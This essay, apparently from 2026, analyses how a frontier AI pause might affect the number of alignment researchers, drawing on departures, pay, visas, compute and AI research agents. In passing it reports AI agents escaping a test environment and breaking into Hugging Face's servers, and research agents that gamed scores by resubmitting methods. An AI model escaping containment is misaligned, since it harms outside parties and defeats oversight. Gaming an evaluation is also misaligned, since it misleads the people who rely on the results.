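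The table is incomplete and includes people from outside the Superalignment team. It gives little evidence of how many people left the field, because those with no listed destination may have continued doing alignment research. Goldman did not say where Uesato went, for example, but Uesato had co-authored Anthropic research by 2025. Some of the other nine may well have made similar moves. None of the six people whose moves are known went into government.

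Leike's move shows that a researcher may lose little when another company wants the same work. He joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, and Fortune (2024) quotes his plans to "continue the superalignment mission" there. His new team would study how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, how to train a strong model with a weaker one, and how to automate alignment research. He changed employers but stayed in the same field and sector.

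Later moves are harder to classify. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left six months later for Thinking Machines, a new AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, another OpenAI safety lead, also went there after leaving OpenAI in November 2024. Thinking Machines was building its own models, so whether Schulman still counted as an alignment researcher depends on what he did there.

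Researchers continued to move from OpenAI to Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2021, and the company they started later hired many of the researchers who left after them. The founders could start it because investors were willing to fund another frontier AI company, which investors could not do during a general halt.

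The Next Web reports that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and that its Mission Alignment team, which the outlet describes as Superalignment's successor, ended in February 2026 after 16 months. OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks, in August 2026, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

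Several senior people also left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. But people do not always leave when their team closes. Achiam stayed for several months after Mission Alignment ended, as chief futurist. Counting disbanded teams would therefore overstate how many researchers left, though it may fairly reflect the loss of groups that had learned to work together.

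### The dismissals and resignations of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company first confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, without naming the researchers. *OpenAI entlässt drei Sicherheitsforscher* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the three had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures while working with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

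The researchers published a letter a week later. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit, to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

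Wang's case seems to have been different. She said she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it immediately. This account comes from ClawBeat's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers hit back* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter article, so the details may be unreliable.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give details of what they had disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers also feared that colleagues would become less willing to disagree openly about safety or to deal with outside evaluators. That could harm safety work even if nobody else left.

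No new jobs have been reported for any of the three researchers. When NASA circulated a list of staff from its closed research centre, managers held being on the list against people who had done nothing wrong. An accusation of mishandling confidential information could hurt the researchers' job prospects more, at least at other AI companies, though a nonprofit that shared their concerns might view it differently.

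David Robinson's resignation became public in the same week. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company's practice of finding and fixing problems after release guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures are growing as its systems become more capable. OpenAI said it was continuing to improve its safety measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that the original news report did not connect his departure with the dismissals. His next job is not publicly known either.

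Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, is the only one of the five to have announced a clear change of direction. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself and said he was leaving the industry altogether. He worked on pretraining, which makes him a capabilities researcher on most definitions, although the news coverage could give the impression that alignment research had lost a specialist. He had also done work useful for safety, including a 2025 paper he co-wrote on making the internal workings of models easier to understand, which *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites. Whether his resignation counts as exit from alignment research depends on how broadly the field is defined.

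According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose even more in 2024, when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI and gave up shares that he said made up 85% of his family's wealth. Some researchers will give up a lot of money to act on their convictions, but two people who did so publicly are a poor guide to the rest.

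Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. How worried researchers are does not reliably predict whether they will leave, because worry can also be a reason to keep working on the problem.

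In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded to build a safer kind of AI, was recruiting and could take at least a few of them. Most people who followed his advice would change sector but stay in the field. Nobody seems to have counted how many followed it.

Critics of LawZero's approach say its system could arrive too late to matter, because frontier models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match. A frontier pause would weaken this objection by giving smaller organisations time to catch up. It might therefore make alignment researchers more willing to leave companies for nonprofits, as long as the nonprofits could pay them.

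### Other employers were still hiring

All of these people lost a funder, a team or a job while the rest of the AI industry was expanding. Fortune (2025) describes AI companies competing hard for researchers, and Anthropic's reputation for safety helping it attract them. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta were offering researchers large stock option packages that they could turn into cash within months. A former OpenAI researcher thought money was the main reason for recent departures from Thinking Machines.

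The competition makes it harder to tell why safety researchers moved. Someone who left OpenAI for Anthropic may have objected to how OpenAI treated safety, received a better offer, or both. A few people, such as Leike, publicly explained why they left, but those who moved mainly for money have less reason to say so.

The field's apparent resilience also depended partly on capabilities research. Anthropic could hire Leike, and give his team models and computing power, because investors and customers were paying for stronger AI. If a pause covered every company, several employers might stop hiring at once, leaving alignment researchers to compete for the remaining posts. Capabilities researchers looking for permitted work might apply for those posts too. The Future Fund's collapse is the closest the field has come to a shortage that affected everyone, but it is also the case where the people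 affected are hardest to trace.

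## The jobs open to AI researchers in a pause

Most specialists in the earlier cases had poor alternatives to their old jobs. Aerospace engineers who found new jobs in 1971 usually took a pay cut, and some Moscow physicists repaired video recorders to survive. AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and other AI companies would want to hire many of them even if frontier development stopped. They could afford to wait through a pause, but they would also have better reasons than the earlier groups to take other work.

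### Pay at companies, nonprofits and universities

Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public gives the clearest recent figure, an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or almost $1.3 million a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per worker in 2025, about six times what Google's staff received before Google went public, after adjusting for inflation (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). OpenAI's British company had 110 staff in 2025, who cost about £2.3 million each on average (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). All these averages include people who do no research, and a few very large pay packages probably raise them.

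The range between employers is very wide. The lowest and highest figures below are ballpark estimates from Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay by a group that studies trends in AI:

| Post | Pay per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc at a university | about $50,000 | Rough estimate |
| Researcher at METR | $286,000 to $503,000 | One vacancy, March 2026 |
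| Researcher at OpenAI | $245,000 to $685,000 | Base salary only |
| Average employee at Anthropic | almost $1.3 million | All compensation, third quarter of 2026 |
| Average employee at OpenAI | $1.5 million | Stock only, 2025 |
| Top researcher at a frontier company | over $30 million | Rough estimate |

METR is a nonprofit, but it advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies. The salary range for the METR vacancy in the table, from Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), overlaps heavily with the OpenAI range, which the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua took from Business Insider. The main difference is that METR has no stock to give, so a researcher who moved there from OpenAI might keep much the same salary but lose a stock award worth several times as much.

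That difference could shrink in a pause. A company barred from building its next model is probably worth less to investors, so its stock awards would fall in value even if it never cut a salary. Recent recruits would be the most affected, because longer-serving staff have often sold some of their stock already. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts the total sold at OpenAI and Anthropic at $14 billion. Someone with a few million dollars saved can work for a nonprofit, wait for two years, or stop working, so bridge funding would make little difference to them. It could make a large difference to a postdoc, who would need 30 years to earn what the average OpenAI employee received in stock in one year.

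### Why the highest pay depends on the race

Epoch AI thinks small differences in ability can produce huge differences in pay among AI researchers. A good idea improves a model that hundreds of millions of people use, so even a slight advantage is worth a lot. Companies also can't easily replace one excellent researcher with several good ones, because they have the computing power for only a limited number of large experiments. Suppose a company can run ten, and an excellent researcher learns something useful from three while a very good one learns something useful from two. Hiring more very good researchers may still yield only two useful results. Competition between companies raises pay further.

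A columnist at Huxiu makes the related argument that employers bid for a person according to what they would lose if a competitor had them. People therefore earn extra pay for relieving a particular bottleneck, and when the bottleneck changes, the extra pay goes to those who can relieve the new one. Someone who can stop a large training run from failing may now save the company several million dollars, or even more than ten million, but that skill would save it nothing if a treaty banned such runs.

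Alignment researchers are therefore in a quite different position from the aerospace engineers, who lost their jobs while their alternatives stayed much the same. A pause that bound every company would end frontier capabilities research, which is the best-paid alternative for many alignment researchers, but their own work could stay legal. A pause might therefore make them easier to keep than they are now, provided that somebody still paid them.

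Capabilities researchers would have to make larger changes, but they would also have plenty of options. Companies could spend years adapting existing models to medicine, law or engineering, and people who understand the models well would be useful for that. OpenAI alone was advertising more than 450 American vacancies in February 2026, in roles from research to sales. Security is another likely destination. On a job board for people who want to work on major global problems, almost half of the recent vacancies at AI companies listed information-security skills. Some alignment researchers already test models for weaknesses that attackers could use, so they could move into security without retraining completely, though most who did would stop doing alignment research.

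Finance is harder to assess because there are no good figures on how many AI researchers have moved there. Trading firms hire machine-learning specialists, and Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI's Superalignment team and founded an investment fund. But such examples should be treated with caution, since the story that the Super Collider's physicists went to Wall Street turned out to be based on very few people.

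### Contracts, shares and visas

AI researchers already change employers often. Huxiu's columnist cites figures from the tracking service People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year, so at least 60% of them must have arrived within that year. The median would therefore be under a year even if nobody had left, so it isn't evidence that people leave quickly.

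Contracts do relatively little to prevent these moves in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the state's courts will not enforce most agreements against working for a competitor. Contracts can restrict moves more in Britain. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. In a pause, a year's pay on these terms would work rather like bridge funding, except that the researcher could not do the research. Confidentiality rules apply almost everywhere, and they matter more for people who know the results of expensive unpublished experiments.

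Unvested stock also gives employees a reason to stay. This incentive shrinks when the company's value falls, so it would be weakest when a pause had made investors nervous. Even a very large incentive can fail. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after one year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

For foreign researchers in the United States, visas may matter more than contracts. OpenAI hired more than 60 foreign employees in the last quarter of 2025, more than in the quarter before, even though the government had just introduced a $100,000 fee for each new application for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Some of them may already have been in the country and not needed a new visa, but a company whose average stock award is $1.5 million can easily afford the fee. For a nonprofit, it could be a quarter of a researcher's salary, and for a university, it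 is two years of a postdoc's pay. The fee therefore makes it harder for foreign alignment researchers to move from a company to a nonprofit or university, where they would most naturally continue their work during a pause.

Foreign researchers would also have less time to decide. A worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Many aerospace engineers put off looking for work for months because they expected to be called back. A researcher on an H-1B could not do that without risking the right to stay, so a pause that started with layoffs could force some researchers abroad even if they would rather wait.

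### Where frontier work might stay legal

Capabilities researchers who wanted to continue their old work would need a country that allowed it and had the computers for it, and few countries would meet both conditions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers in March 2025, and China about 15%. These shares are approximate, because the sample covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and both countries have built much more since.

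If the United States paused alone, China would be the obvious place for large training runs. Its companies pay well. According to a headhunter's account in the Huxiu article, the most sought-after new PhDs earn 8 to 9 million yuan a year, or more than $1 million, though no company has confirmed this. Chinese researchers working in America might well accept such an offer. Americans and Europeans would find the move harder because of language, family, export rules and suspicion on both sides. If China paused too, researchers who moved would be competing for a small number of machines, because the remaining countries had only about a tenth of the computing power in the 2025 sample, split among many of them. American scientists who wanted to leave in 2025 similarly found few posts abroad.

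Alignment research usually needs far less computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each attempt to fix a small model's behaviour had about 30 minutes on a single advanced chip. That allows at most a few times 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, thousands of times fewer than the 10²² at which the strictest treaty proposal would start to require approval. Researchers could legally do this kind of work at home, as long as the rules counted only the new training and not the operations used to train the original model.

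### How many alignment researchers there are

One estimate from 2025 put the AI safety field at about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in governance, policy and other non-technical work. It was made by listing organisations and judging from their websites and publications how many people worked on safety. The estimate is less reliable for large companies, where many engineers do some alignment research without belonging to an alignment team. The figures for earlier years had also been revised upwards, which suggests that the 2025 total is too low as well. The estimate also had the technical field growing by 21% a year, so there may have been at least 700 technical researchers by late 2026.

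Because the technical field is so small, its size depends heavily on which jobs are counted. Anthropic plans to move a hundred or more staff into alignment, security and safeguards. They would equal at least an eighth of the field if all of them counted, but hardly any of it if most go into ordinary security.

Training programmes bring in many newcomers. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs beginners with experienced alignment researchers, has trained 446 people in four years, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. A late 2025 survey by MATS is of limited use because only 123 people answered and successful alumni were probably more willing to reply. Its figures are also inconsistent, since the table shows at least 83% of each group at AI safety organisations, but the summary gives a range that starts at 50%. Adding up the alumni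 of different programmes would overstate the number of newcomers because some people attend more than one. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship.

About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in summer 2026. All the fellowships together expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish that year, several times the 2025 estimate for the whole technical field. There is no shortage of people who want to enter the field, but employers struggle to find senior researchers who can choose a good problem and supervise others. A pause that drove away 50 recent fellows would therefore do much less harm than one that drove away 50 supervisors, even though the headcount would fall by the same amount.

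### Would they leave?

Supporters and opponents of a pause have both predicted what researchers would do, though usually in passing. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would probably not cover every country, and that the AI researchers who cared least about safety would go to work, some of them remotely, for companies in the countries it left out. The Future of Life Institute's more hopeful open letter of the same year, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and for developers to spend the time making existing systems safer and easier to understand.

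Both predictions can be right, because Belrose was describing the researchers least likely to do alignment work. Capabilities researchers might move to permissive countries while alignment researchers stayed. That would weaken the pause, even though it would be good for the size of the alignment field.

The strongest reason to expect alignment researchers to stay is that their employers could keep paying them. Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, all of it from models that already existed. It also had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its staff cost only about 15% of its average quarterly revenue. NASA's contractors had no comparable income or reserves when Apollo ended, because their one main customer had stopped buying.

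Computing power is a larger cost for the company than payroll, though. Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of it, roughly 18 years of revenue at the 2026 rate. It presumably signed those contracts expecting much stronger models to bring in much more money. A wait of 60 or 90 days would not disrupt this plan, but a halt of several years might force the company to renegotiate the contracts or cut costs sharply. Alignment teams could be vulnerable to those cuts because they earn no money directly. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. A halt would remove that threat if it bound everyone, but not if a company paused alone.

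Many alignment researchers also want the work done for reasons other than money. Jacob Coxon gave up his first Anthropic shares, and others have turned down large sums. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading the protests inside their companies. People who have campaigned for a slowdown seem unlikely to quit alignment research when one happens. But signing a letter takes little sacrifice, and protesters attract more attention than colleagues who took the job because it was interesting and well paid. There may be many such colleagues, and they would be the first to leave when pay fell.

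A pause could even weaken the motive to do alignment research. Some people do it because they think catastrophe is close, and a treaty that seemed to work would give them less reason to think so. They might reasonably move to biosecurity or to verifying the treaty, which would use some of their skills but leave alignment problems unsolved.

### How many would remain

A simple calculation shows how much the length of a pause matters. It is only an illustration, and its rates are assumptions. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers when a pause starts, nobody new joins, and those still in the field leave at a constant monthly rate h. After T months, the number remaining is:

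100 · exp(−hT)

| Monthly rate of leaving | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 36 months | After 36 months, if a quarter of leavers return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 89 | 70 | 77 |
| 4% | 89 | 62 | 24 | 43 |

The choice between 1% and 4% changes the result by only eight people over three months, but by 46 over three years. In the worst case in the table, 76 people leave and 19 come back. Those returns nearly double the number of people available, but the field is still less than half its original size.

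The lower rate is close to what seems to happen in good times. If 80% of MATS alumni are still in the field an average of about two years after finishing, they have been leaving at roughly 1% a month, and some of the other 20% probably never took a job in the field. The higher rate is plausible for a single employer. If about 14 of OpenAI's 30 safety researchers left within nine months in 2024, the rate was 7% a month, though several of them continued the same work elsewhere. The 25% return rate is slightly optimistic compared with Ware's survey, in which about 18% of the laid-off aerospace professionals had gone back within about two years.

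The rate of leaving matters more than the share who return. If 100 researchers leave at a rate of 4% a month and none return, 24 remain after three years. Halving the rate to 2% raises that to 49, while bringing back a quarter of the leavers raises it to 43. Spending money to keep people would therefore do somewhat more good than equally successful efforts to bring them back, at least if the two cost about the same.

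The most doubtful assumption is that everyone has the same chance of leaving. If half of the researchers instead leave at 1% a month and the other half at 7%, the average still starts at 4%, and 89 of every 100 remain after three months, as before. But after three years 39 remain instead of 24, because the people most likely to leave have already gone. A government that measured departures in the first three months of a pause and projected them forward could therefore be far too pessimistic. It could also be too optimistic, since the rate could jump later, when a grant ends or a company runs short of money.

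Newcomers would also change the result. If one person joined each month, and newcomers left at the same 4% rate as everyone else, the field would have 19 more people after three years than without them. Fellowships have so many applicants that the field could probably recruit far more than one person a month, as long as young people still thought it had a future and enough senior researchers remained to train them.

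### Work that AI agents can do

The calculation treats every researcher as equally hard to replace, but AI agents can now do part of the job. Chen and colleagues had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten well-known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it, checked the score and tried again.

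The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model is honest in 40% of test cases and training raises this to 70%, the method has achieved half of the possible improvement. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the results. This mean is zero if a method fails to improve the model's result on even one test, so an agent could not get a high score by doing well on only one easy test. Chen and colleagues also kept one test hidden, and the best methods improved the model's results on it for all ten failures.

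For comparison, 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and could not improve it after seeing the score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. A person allowed that many attempts would also have done better. The agents also needed monitoring, which caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. But the price difference is so large that it hardly matters who would win a fair contest.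 For problems that already have good tests, a small team with agents could probably do what a much larger team used to do, and a pause would not take existing models away from it.

There is less evidence that models can choose what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' judgement 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs a score could easily be 10 points off by luck, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it. The sample is too small to show that models are getting worse at this, but there is no sign that they are getting better.

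A much larger study of AI research in general points the same way. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered much the same problems and methods as the published work but rarely included the specific approaches that researchers used. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI marked the AI proposals down most on their chance of success. The ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they were mostly bad ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked.

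People also decided what the agents in Chen's experiment should try to do. They chose the ten failures and the tests, and they picked problems where success is easy to measure. No such test exists for the problem that most worries people who want a pause, which is whether a model much smarter than its supervisors is deceiving them. If 24 of 100 researchers were left after three years, agents could replace many of those who had gone, but the result would depend heavily on whether the 24 included the few people who can design such a test.
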